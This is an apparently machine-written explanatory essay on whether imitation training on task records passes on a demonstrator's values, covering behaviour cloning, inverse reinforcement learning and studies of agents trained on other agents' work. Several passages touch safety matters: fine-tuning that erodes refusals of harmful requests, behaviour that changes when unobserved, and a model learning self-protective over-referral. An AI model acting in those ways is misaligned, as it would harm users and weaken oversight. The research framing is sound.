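# Whether task demonstrations pass on the demonstrator's values

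## What a demonstration contains and what would count as passing on a value

Artificial intelligence systems acquire much of their skill by imitation. A developer collects records of completed tasks, such as repairing code or answering a client's letter, and trains a model to produce the same kind of output. Each record is a demonstration, and the person or model that did the work is the demonstrator. Developers usually pick demonstrations for how well they teach the task, but the demonstrator's priorities and scruples may also have influenced the work. If the model learns these along with the task, anyone who trains it on examples of good work is also shaping its character, perhaps without meaning to.

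### How models learn from recorded work

A large language model passes through several stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything before it, so the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product of small predictions:

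π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The later stages, together called post-training, turn this predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of particular responses that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model, using either the teacher's finished text alone or its probabilities as well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car at a crossroads. An imitator learns that the expert turned right, while a student in the stricter sense of distillation learns that the teacher gave turning right a probability of 80%.

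It matters here whose work the model learns from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole field into learning from material that others supply and learning from the model's own attempts. Demonstrations belong to the first group.

Current systems mix the two, as Meta did in training Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026) describes distilling it from a larger model, Muse Spark, during pretraining, then adding problem-solving demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning, more distillation and reinforcement learning. The team collected records of Muse Spark at work and kept those that had earned a high enough reward. They threw out records that revealed which model had written them, to avoid "transferring unintended identity behavior", so they expected the records to pass on something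 besides skill. The other filters they list for these records deal with formatting and leftover debris, and none checks how Muse Spark settled a conflict between, say, speed and candour.

Some evidence suggests that the fine-tuning stage matters a good deal. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the stances models take and found that supervised fine-tuning set them early. Later training on widely used sets of preferred and rejected answers moved the stances very little, because the two kinds of answer hardly differed in the values they expressed. When the researchers widened that difference, later training could override the earlier stances.

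### What the record leaves open

A standard demonstration is a list of situations, each paired with what the expert did in it. It does not include the expert's reasons. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish "how" an expert acts from "why", and plain imitation deals only with the "how".

Yet most instructions leave some choices to the worker. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 everyday tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and to six language models from 2023 and 2024, running each model 100 times per task. Three-quarters of the people chose to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market for 11% more than a chain store charged, while most of the models rarely did. When asked to work out a restaurant bill with tip, the people added nearly 20% on average, while GPT-3.5 regularly added less than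 10%. On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the people. These differences may not reflect values, since a 20% tip may express generosity or just American custom. But the study shows that competent workers complete the same task in different ways, and one worker's records would give a learner examples of only that worker's way.

Two equally skilled software engineers might fix the same tickets (written requests to repair a fault or add a feature) equally well. Occasionally, each finds a fault unrelated to the ticket. The reporting engineer adds a note about it, and the silent engineer closes the ticket without mentioning it. Nobody asked for the notes, and a developer who selects records by whether the repair works will accept both engineers' records.

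The engineer who reports the stray fault may not be more conscientious than the one who stays silent, because deciding which faults deserve a mention also takes judgement. *PROBE* (2026) compared the faults that coding agents find in a body of software with those that its maintainers later chose to fix. The best of ten models recovered only 20.8% of the maintainers' faults, and no more than 8.1% of any model's findings matched one. The agents' other findings were often real faults, but mostly not ones the maintainers went on to fix. A silent engineer might therefore be indifferent, or might have judged the stray fault harmless.

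Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* that people change how they perform a task when they intend someone to learn from it. Engineers closing tickets aren't trying to teach anyone, so nothing prompts them to make their reasons clear.

### Values and their neighbours

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies much survey research, lists six features that all values share. The most relevant here is that values "transcend specific actions and situations", which for Schwartz (2022) separates them from norms and attitudes. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may be relevant at work, in sport and among friends. A value in this sense is a standing priority that settles choices across many kinds of situation. An accountant who values honesty over convenience corrects an error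 that no client would have spotted, and also admits missing a deadline.

Several other things look similar in a record of work:

- A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow. A programming team may require a second person to approve every change, and complain when someone skips this.
- A habit of work is a regular way of doing one kind of task, such as writing the test before the code. It may or may not express a value.
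- A writing style concerns how the work reads. One adviser opens every letter with thanks, another with the conclusion.
- A stated opinion is what someone answers when asked, for instance that software companies should have to publish their security faults. The person may or may not act on it.

The engineer's notes might come from concern for whoever uses the software, from a team rule, or from a personal checklist. A learner might copy only their style and end every reply with "I also noticed", even when it had noticed nothing.

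Machine-learning papers often use "value" more loosely. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines values, in its instructions to human raters, as character traits or behaviours expressed in text, and includes humour as an example. Other studies measure values by agreement with a group's survey answers. A finding that "values transfer" may therefore concern jokes or opinions, and may not support conclusions about conduct.

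A regularity that a model learned in training may not be a norm at all. In *In Search of Machine Normativity*, Anagnou and Salge (2026) count a pattern as a norm only if members of a group sustain it through their reactions to one another and a similar group could have settled on a different pattern. This requires each member to have something at stake that the others can affect. They apply the test to an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model that knows the right answer reads that several other participants have given the same wrong one, and often switches to theirs. The other participants are lines of text and can do nothing to the model, but it behaves as though their approval mattered. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated stake", which the model inherited from the writing of people for whom approval did matter.

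One could reply that human raters enforce a norm when they reward a model during training. Anagnou and Salge accept this, but note that the developer supplied the stake and that the reward is gone once the model is in use. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the philosopher Gubelmann's more generous view that such training brings models into norm-governed practices, but answers that people merely use models within those practices. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes a middle position, arguing that models track norms and adjust to correction but do not own their commitments in a way that would let anyone hold them responsible.

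Most of this disagreement is about what to call the behaviour, and an experimenter can measure whether a learner reports stray faults without settling it. But it is relevant to what a learner can get from watching. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer model among agents that shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. When the agents also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomer copied the quirks along with the rule, and kept copying them when the researchers penalised it for doing so. The newcomer learned from transcripts, without any change to its weights, so fine-tuning might work differently. Still, the model seems not to have learned from observed behaviour alone which parts of it the group cared about.

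### Transfer within the task and beyond it

Suppose a model trained on the reporting engineer's records receives new tickets and reports the stray faults it meets. This is transfer within the task, because the model repeats the demonstrator's value-laden choices on the same kind of work. The same model might also mention a clause that would hurt the tenant when summarising a lease, even though the clause is outside the question, or volunteer that a figure it gave an hour earlier was wrong. If training on the engineer's records makes it do these things more often, there is transfer beyond the task, since the records contained no leases and no admissions of error.

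Only transfer beyond the task supports the strong claim that the demonstrator passed on a value. By definition, a value settles choices across many kinds of situation, so behaviour in only one kind is not enough to distinguish a value from a habit. For example, the habit "After a repair, list other faults" would produce every note in the engineer's records but have no bearing on leases.

Training can produce narrow improvements that do not generalize. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether models can work out and follow the norms of a simulated group while completing a task. Fine-tuning on examples of compliant action raised task completion from 23.5% to 43.1%, but the share of runs in which the model both finished the task and respected the norm rose only from zero to 2.0%. Adding practice in judging other agents' behaviour raised that share to 13.7%, though the norms tested were from the same family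 as those in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise found that training on dilemmas close to one of its safety tests improved results on that test but not on held-out measures of misconduct.

Askell and Carlsmith, at the same company, expect the opposite in other cases. They write in *Claude's Constitution* that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Their example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, and comes to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. They offer this as their present understanding and give no measurements there.

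The boundary between the two kinds of transfer is blurry in practice. Finding a stray error in a spreadsheet is much like finding one in code, while admitting one's own mistake is less similar. The same notes could also come from either candour or thoroughness, which lead to different behaviour on some tasks. For example, a candid but careless worker admits mistakes without looking for other people's. A convincing test would therefore use several tasks that vary in how closely they resemble the demonstrated one, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

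### The experiment that would settle it

With the two engineers, an ideal experiment would run as follows.

1. Match the demonstrators on skill and make sure they differ in one value. This means checking that they find equally many stray faults when told to look, and that their difference in candour also appears away from the tickets. Otherwise they may differ only in a habit.
2. Have both complete the same tickets, and keep only correct repairs. From these, build one set with all the tickets and another with only those where neither engineer met a stray fault. The first set includes visible differences in conduct, and the second does not.
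3. Train a separate learner on each engineer's records, starting from identical copies of one model, with the same settings and several repetitions.
4. Test the learners on new tickets and then on unrelated tasks, including some where candour costs something.
5. Give the same tests to an untrained control, meaning a copy of the starting model that has seen neither engineer's work.

Comparing the paired learners with each other tests whether the engineers' difference was passed on, while comparing them with the control shows how much their candour changed overall. Let M₀ be the control's score for candour, c the change that any fine-tuning on tickets would cause, and t the change due to a particular engineer's priorities. If these effects are additive, the learners score M₀ + c + t(reporting) and M₀ + c + t(silent), and subtracting one from the other removes M₀ and c. Suppose the control volunteers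 a problem in 40% of cases, the reporting engineer's learner in 30% and the silent engineer's in 10%. The 20-point gap between the learners suggests that the engineers' difference was passed on, but both learners became less candid than the model they started from.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses pairs of students because training also changes a student by teaching it the format and making it drift towards typical outputs. Subtracting one student's change from the other's removes only the effects they share, and three confounds can differ between them.

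One is a change in how readily the learner refuses requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took harmless requests, reworded them so that a safety-trained model tended to refuse, and paired them with their original harmless answers. Fine-tuning on these pairs made three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. If one engineer's records happened to include more tickets that sound dangerous, the learner trained on them could look less ethical for reasons unrelated to the engineer's values.

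A grader may also mistake a scrupulous tone for actual scruples, because fine-tuning "installs the voice of the answer template" (*The Balloon Effect*, 2026). Scoring the learner's actions with its phrasing removed reduces this risk.

The last is a general loss of ability. A learner can report only the faults it notices, so its reporting rate is the share it notices multiplied by the share of those it reports. A learner that notices half the faults and reports 80% of them scores 40%, and so does one that notices 80% and reports half of those, despite their quite different priorities. Success at the task also doesn't show that a learner behaved well. *NormAct* (2026) tests planning systems on household tasks with unspoken social rules. When returning shared objects or washing used dishes, the planners achieved the stated goal more than 60% of the time but never complied with the relevant norm.

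Something close to this experiment exists. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained versions of one model to side with opposite groups on survey questions that divide Americans by party, education or religion. These became paired teachers. Each answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, covering pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school arithmetic, and the researchers fine-tuned separate students on the answers. They then counted how many survey questions a student answered as the majority of group 1 would (n₁) and as the majority of group 2 would (n₂), and defined

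agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

preference gap = agreement of group 1's student − agreement of group 2's student

The gap was positive for all three task sets, all three student models and all three social divisions, and it also appeared on survey questions not used to train the teachers. The researchers also recorded teachers' and students' accuracy on the tasks, which helps address the worry about lost ability.

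This is evidence that task answers containing no opinions can pass on a teacher's leanings on unrelated questions. However, the teachers were unusual because the researchers had trained opinions into them, and the gap is between the two students, so it doesn't show how far either moved from its starting point. The gap also measures only stated opinions. Giving one party's answers to a survey doesn't show whether a student would mention a fault that nobody asked about.

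## How imitation copies the demonstrator's choices

A learner can pick up a demonstrator's priorities most directly by copying the choices that express them. The standard method is behaviour cloning, in which the learner predicts the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation without modelling the demonstrator's goals. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text, where the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token.

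### What the loss rewards

Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how badly the learner predicts. For behaviour cloning the usual choice is

L(π) = Σ −log π(a | s)

The sum runs over every recorded situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, and π(a | s) is the learner's probability of taking that action in s. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated action adds 0.11 to the sum if its probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the learner to minimize the sum.

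Suppose one kind of situation comes up N times, and the demonstrator takes a certain action in k of them. If the learner gives that action probability p each time, these situations add to the loss

−k log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when k/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = k/N, so the best prediction is the demonstrator's own frequency.

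Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version for whole sequences of actions. Let Π be the set of policies (ways of choosing actions) that the learner can represent, and suppose that the demonstrator's policy is one of them. After n recorded sequences, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π| / δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the sequences that the learner would produce with those that the demonstrator would produce. The gap closes as n grows, even if the demonstrator acts partly at random.

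The theorem holds whether or not the demonstrator acts well. The loss does not depend on whether an action was honest or useful, or on whether the developer meant to teach it. Copying a choice lowers the loss if the choice is regular in the data and the learner can represent the regularity. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that learners can pick up the faults of imperfect experts this way, particularly in unusual cases, and describe methods that reduce an expert's influence when the data look unreliable. But such methods need some standard of good work, and testing whether the repair works does not distinguish the engineer who reports from the one who stays silent.

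### The engineers' notes in numbers

Suppose the reporting engineer completes 1,000 tickets, of which 50 expose an unrelated fault, and writes a note about 45 of those faults. The silent engineer completes the same tickets and writes no notes. Their records are the same on the other 950 tickets.

In each record, the choice comes right after the description of the repair, where the next token either begins a note or closes the reply. On the reporting engineer's records of the 50 tickets with a stray fault, a learner that gives the note a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 34.7 on this choice. The loss falls to 16.3 at 0.9 but rises to 23.5 at 0.99, because the five tickets without a note then add much more to it. Training on these records therefore pushes the learner towards 0.9, while training on the silent engineer's records pushes it towards zero.

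The loss is also lower if the learner works out which tickets call for a note. A learner that could not tell them apart would minimise its loss by giving a note a probability of 4.5% on every ticket, for a total of about 184. On 1,000 new tickets of the same kind, it would write about 45 notes, only two or three of them on tickets with a real stray fault. Recognising the faults reduces the loss to 16, so training strongly favours doing so if the learner can.

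In practice, a language model arrives with habits from pretraining, and a short round of fine-tuning may move it only part of the way to 0.9. Fifty tickets is also a small sample, and an engineer with the same inclination could easily have written 42 notes or 48. If the developer pools both engineers' records and nothing in the text reveals who is working, the best estimate becomes 45 notes in 100 chances, which matches neither engineer's rate. The result also depends on how the developer runs the finished model. Sampling from its probabilities reproduces the 0.9 rate, but always taking the most likely option makes the model write a note every time when the probability is 0.9 and never when it is 0.45.

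Behaviour cloning gives a clear reason to expect transfer within the task, but no comparable reason to expect transfer beyond it. The loss is a sum over recorded situations, so a narrow habit of mentioning faults in code and a general tendency to be candid can have the same loss on all 1,000 tickets. Which one the model learns depends on what it was like before training and on which solutions training reaches more easily, and the engineer's records don't determine either of these.

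Imitation can copy a demonstrator's habitual lapses as easily as their scruples. Driving is a plausible example. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* measured drivers on set routes in Los Angeles and found clear evidence that many of them made "California Rolls", slowing down at stop signs without stopping. The study suggested building such data into autonomous vehicles so that they would drive more like people, for instance to avoid being hit from behind. A car that imitated these drivers faithfully would break the law about as often as they do, perhaps for a defensible reason.

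It is less clear whether any car on the road has learned to roll through stop signs this way. While demonstrating version 12 of Tesla's driving software, chief executive Elon Musk said that it has no line of code for stopping at stop signs and that it learns from videos of human driving (InsideEVs). That would make learned rolling stops possible, but it doesn't show that they happened. Tesla did recall cars over rolling stops in February 2022, when about 60,000 had the software (Fortune, 2023), but that was before version 12 and is not evidence of imitation.

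### Mistakes that lead away from the record

A coding agent takes many steps, and each one changes the situation it faces next. The demonstrations cover the situations that the demonstrator's actions led to. Once the learner does something the demonstrator would not have done, it may face a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the learner's chance of choosing differently from the demonstrator in the situations that the demonstrator meets. If each step can cost between 0 and 1, then

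learner's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T²ε

The bound contains T² because one mistake can lead to others. An error at the first step can spoil all T steps, an error at the second can spoil T − 1, and so on. Adding these up and multiplying by the error rate ε gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, errors that didn't lead to others would spoil 0.1 steps on average, while the bound allows 10. Doubling the task's length doubles the first figure and quadruples the second. In many tasks, errors spoil fewer steps than the bound allows, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some tasks the total does grow with the square of the length.

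Later theory has softened this result. Foster and colleagues show that if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the task's length. Their result assumes that the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable in the worst case. An engineer who reports nine out of ten stray faults, with no visible pattern in which ones go unreported, is an example of this second kind of demonstrator.

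The self-driving car company Waymo (2018) trained a driving network purely by imitation. The network got stuck behind a parked vehicle and could not recover after drifting off its path on a curve. Waymo's explanation was that expert drivers do not climb curbs or get into near-collisions to show a network how to recover.

Competent demonstrators leave few examples of some kinds of conduct. An engineer who rarely breaks anything, for instance, rarely has to admit to a breakage, and selecting only successful records removes even more of these examples. If an agent trained on this engineer's work deletes the wrong file, the records contain nothing about whether to say so, although this is when honesty matters most. Whatever the agent does next will have to come from its earlier training or from some broader lesson it drew from the records.

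Ross and colleagues offer a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the developer adds these answers to the data and trains again. With enough rounds, and if the expert can usually recover from the learner's mistakes, the learner's total error grows in proportion to T instead of T². For the engineer, the method would collect the missing examples, such as what to write after deleting a colleague's file. But it requires the engineer to stay available throughout training, which Foster and colleagues note can be expensive or impossible.

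### Copying a cue in place of the reason

A learner can also match the demonstrator's choices by relying on the wrong feature of the situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One learner sees the road and the dashboard, and another sees only the road. Both predict the recorded braking well, but when they drive, the learner that sees the dashboard does badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light was an excellent predictor during the demonstrations because it was on only when the human had just braked for some good reason.

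De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on several simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to what the learner could see. In the video game Pong, this meant drawing a small number on the screen. Learners with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the other learners did but scored lower when they played. An earlier driving experiment, which de Haan and colleagues cite, found the same pattern. A learner that saw the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one that did not, but it averaged about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. These results varied considerably between runs.

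A learner could make the same mistake with the engineer's notes. Suppose most of the 45 reported faults were near a programmer's "to do" comment, because untidy code attracts both. The learner could reach the right reporting rate by reporting whatever is near such a comment. It would look conscientious on new tickets from the same software, but it would fail to report serious faults in software without those comments and report trivial ones in software full of them. More tickets from the same source would not help, because the comments would still predict what the engineer noted.

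Holding back some of the engineer's tickets as a test therefore cannot rule this out. It would help to plant the same fault with and without the comment and see whether the learner's behaviour changes. De Haan and colleagues' remedy also relies on intervention. If a situation has n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of features that the demonstrator might be responding to, so ten features give 1,024 sets. Their method trains one network that can act on any of these sets. It then finds the right set either by asking the demonstrator about situations where the sets lead to different actions, or by trying the sets out and seeing which earns the most reward. Only asking the demonstrator would be much use for stray faults, because the task's reward is the same whether or not anyone writes a note.

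Researchers have repeatedly found this failure and given it different names. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies learners that repeat their previous action because demonstrators tend to repeat theirs. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further examples, including a driving system that learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each example has needed either its own fix or costly expert help during training, and no one has shown that a fix designed for one example works on another.

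Even a learner that found the right cue might not share the engineer's motive. It might respond only to serious faults, as the engineer does, without representing the users those faults could hurt. Inferring goals from behaviour requires a different method.

### Agents trained on other agents' work

Developers now routinely train coding agents on records of other agents at work, and three studies from 2026 examine what these records pass on besides solutions. All three cover work habits, such as the order in which an agent reads and edits files, but none tests whether the trained agent shares the values of the agent it learned from.

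The most direct comparison of a teacher with its student comes from Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the student was SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model fine-tuned on the teacher's records. Oderinwale took 284 of the teacher's runs and 498 of the student's on a standard set of software repairs, and reduced each to a series of actions such as searching, editing and running a test. The measure of difference was the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' action frequencies p and q:

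JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the models have no actions in common. The divergence between teacher and student was 0.25. It averaged 0.52 between models from different generations of the same family, and was 0.53 for one model run in two different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools).

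The move that most distinguished the teacher from other agents was creating a file and then immediately running a test. This was also the student's most distinctive move, although the student overused it by a factor of 6.0, compared with 9.7 for the teacher. The student's actions were less varied overall.

Behaviour cloning predicts this likeness between student and teacher, but the comparison lacks a control. Oderinwale's ten agents do not include the student's base model before training on the teacher's work, so we can't tell how much of the likeness was already there. Teacher and student also shared a harness, which may explain some of the likeness but probably not all of it, since other generations of Claude ran in that harness too and differed more. The evidence that copying the teacher helped is weak, since successful student runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and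 failed runs shared 19.3%.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRID-GYM*, come closer to isolating a single habit. They had several teacher models find the code responsible for a reported fault and leave a comment there with a plan for fixing it. Students trained on successful runs by Claude or Qwen3-235B got better at repairing software, while those trained on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini got worse. Xie and colleagues identified the difference as o3-mini's tendency to write its reasoning in one turn and call a tool in the next. Its student began producing turns that contained only reasoning and did not learn to call tools at all.

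The researchers then joined each piece of reasoning to the action after it and changed nothing else in the records. Training on the edited records worked. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the turns caused the harm, because the tasks, solutions and teacher were the same. All of these records had passed a check for success, so the check did not prevent the habit. The student also became far more extreme than its teacher, which did call its tools. One possible explanation is something like the copycat problem, with each turn of reasoning making another more likely.

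In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers to find which habits make a good teacher. They collected 8,100 successful runs from each teacher on a common set of command-line tasks and trained the same two student models on them. They also measured the share of each teacher's actions that followed a look at the relevant file or folder. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate test of command-line work.

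| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions preceded by a relevant look | Larger student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 7.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 13.4% | 20.6% |

The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, and the students' ranking follows how often their teachers looked before acting. Four teachers are too few to establish much, but an experiment on the loss gives firmer support. Yang and colleagues let the student read DeepSeek's inspection commands and their results, but excluded those turns from the loss so that the student wasn't trained to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that fall may reflect having fewer turns to learn from, but when they excluded equal numbers of turns, excluding inspections of relevant files still lowered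 the score more than excluding other inspections.

These scores measure success, so we can only infer from them that students learned the habit of looking first. The teacher's own habit also depended on its instructions. When Yang and colleagues told Claude to inspect everything thoroughly before changing anything, the share of actions preceded by a relevant look rose to 6.6%, and its student's score rose by about four points. A developer who records a model at work therefore captures its behavior under one prompt, and it may behave differently under another.

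Looking before editing gets more tasks done, though it may also express caution. Claude's own success on the training tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4% under the new instruction. An agent could learn the habit only because it works, and would then have no reason to extend it to anything that doesn't help finish the job. The reporting engineer's notes don't help close a ticket, so they would better test whether a student also copies choices that serve someone else.

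## What observed work reveals about the values behind it

Behaviour cloning copies recorded choices, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain them. A learner that correctly inferred why the reporting engineer writes notes could apply that reason to a lease, where it has no earlier choice to copy. But if two different values would have led to exactly the same records, no training method can tell from those records alone which value the engineer held.

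### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour with a high total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem. They assumed that observed behaviour was the best possible under some reward function and tried to find that function. The main difficulty is that many functions fit the same behaviour. A function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no alternative would score higher. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a function under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible.

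People don't always act optimally, so later methods allow for lapses. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person takes a course of action ζ with probability

P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the way and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the available courses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Courses with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a course about 2.7 times as likely. To infer the reward, the learner adjusts R until the recorded behaviour is as probable as possible.

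Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and learned how much each feature counted for or against a route. On new trips, the model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's on average, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always predicted the fastest route. Some of that modest gain may come from better estimates of how long turns take, rather than from knowledge of drivers' priorities.

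An observer can infer a goal without adopting it. Ziebart and colleagues suggest using their model to warn drivers about traffic ahead, and a program that did this could predict which turns a driver would avoid without sharing that preference. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) mentions that biologists have used the method to study animals, and they do not adopt the animals' goals by doing so. For an agent to pursue the inferred reward, the developer has to take the further step of training it on that reward by reinforcement learning, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe. A language model might therefore describe the reporting engineer's priorities accurately and still close its own tickets without comment.

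### Three notes and a manager

The two engineers make a small inference problem. Suppose that an engineer who cares about the software's users writes a note about 90% of stray faults, and an indifferent engineer about 10%. In the formula of Ziebart and colleagues, a note is then worth about 2.2 units more than silence to the caring engineer and 2.2 units less to the indifferent one. A learner that doesn't know which kind of engineer it is watching can update its opinion by Bayes' rule:

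odds after the record = odds before × P(record | caring) / P(record | indifferent)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. On a ticket with no stray fault, both kinds of engineer make the repair and close the ticket, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The learner can learn how to repair software from the 950 such tickets in the earlier example, but nothing about whether the engineer cares.

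Each reported fault multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so three reported faults multiply them by 729. A learner that started with even odds would then put the probability that the engineer cares at 99.9%. A learner that started by believing that 1 engineer in 100 cares would reach 88%. Each fault the engineer doesn't report divides the odds by 9, which cancels one report. But the learner has to notice that fault for itself, because a ticket with an unreported fault looks the same in the record as a ticket with no fault.

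A third kind of engineer doesn't care about users but also reports 90% of stray faults, because their manager reads every ticket and hates surprises. Each note has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1 between caring about users and pleasing the manager, so no number of notes can distinguish the two. If the three explanations start out equally likely, three notes reduce the probability of indifference to 0.07% and leave the other two at just under 50% each.

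Tickets that the manager never sees would help distinguish an engineer who cares about users from one who only wants to please the manager. If the first still leaves notes on 90% of those tickets and the second's rate drops to 10%, notes on three out of three tickets favour caring by 729 to 1. But an engineer may never feel quite unobserved while a developer is collecting their work. The difference also matters for how the engineer's values carry over to other tasks. Someone who cares about users has a reason to warn a tenant about a bad clause, while someone who only wants to please a manager has a reason only if the manager would approve.

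### Different rewards, the same choices

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a whole family of rewards that lead to the same best behaviour. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and change the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This change, called potential-based shaping, never alters which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the environment.

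The new reward leaves behavior unchanged because the agent loses on leaving a situation whatever it gained on arriving. Suppose Φ is 5 when the engineer has just spotted a stray fault and 0 everywhere else. Spotting the fault adds 5γ to the reward. The next step subtracts 5, whether the engineer writes a note or closes the ticket, and this loss is discounted to 5γ because it comes one step later, so the two cancel. An engineer with the new reward would enjoy finding faults and dislike moving on from them, while one with the original reward would have neither feeling, but both would write the same notes.

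This ambiguity does little harm because both rewards make the same choices optimal in every environment. A learner that inferred the wrong one would still act as the engineer would.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found a more troublesome ambiguity. They asked what would remain unknown about a demonstrator's reward even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator chooses noisily, in either of two standard models, the data can't rule out potential-based shaping or a second change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the average the same.

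Suppose that half of all notes lead to a fix and people ignore the rest. A results-minded engineer gets 10 units of value from a note that leads to a fix and none from one that people ignore. A dutiful engineer gets 5 units from writing a note, whatever happens to it. Both expect 5 units per note, so they write notes equally often. If the maintainers then stop reading notes, the results-minded engineer no longer has a reason to write them, but the dutiful engineer continues.

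A learner that had only seen the earlier tickets could not have predicted which would happen. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever actions have different chances of leading to each outcome than they had during learning, the records place almost no limit on the learned reward. The proof requires rewards to depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action, but many ordinary motives do, such as wanting a fault fixed.

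A perfectly consistent demonstrator reveals less about their values than an inconsistent one. An engineer who reports every stray fault shows that they prefer reporting to staying silent, but not how strongly. If the engineer reports nine in ten, a learner with the right model of lapses can also estimate the strength of that preference.

One remedy, suggested by Skalse and colleagues, is to combine data from several environments, for instance by watching the demonstrator on one team that acts on notes and another that ignores them. Asking for comparisons would also help, because an engineer could say whether a note that led to a fix was better than one that nobody read. In Skalse and colleagues' analysis, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of behaviour would determine the reward for everything that can happen, provided that people's errors in comparing follow a particular pattern.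 But both remedies require data beyond the usual records of finished work.

### Goals and mistakes

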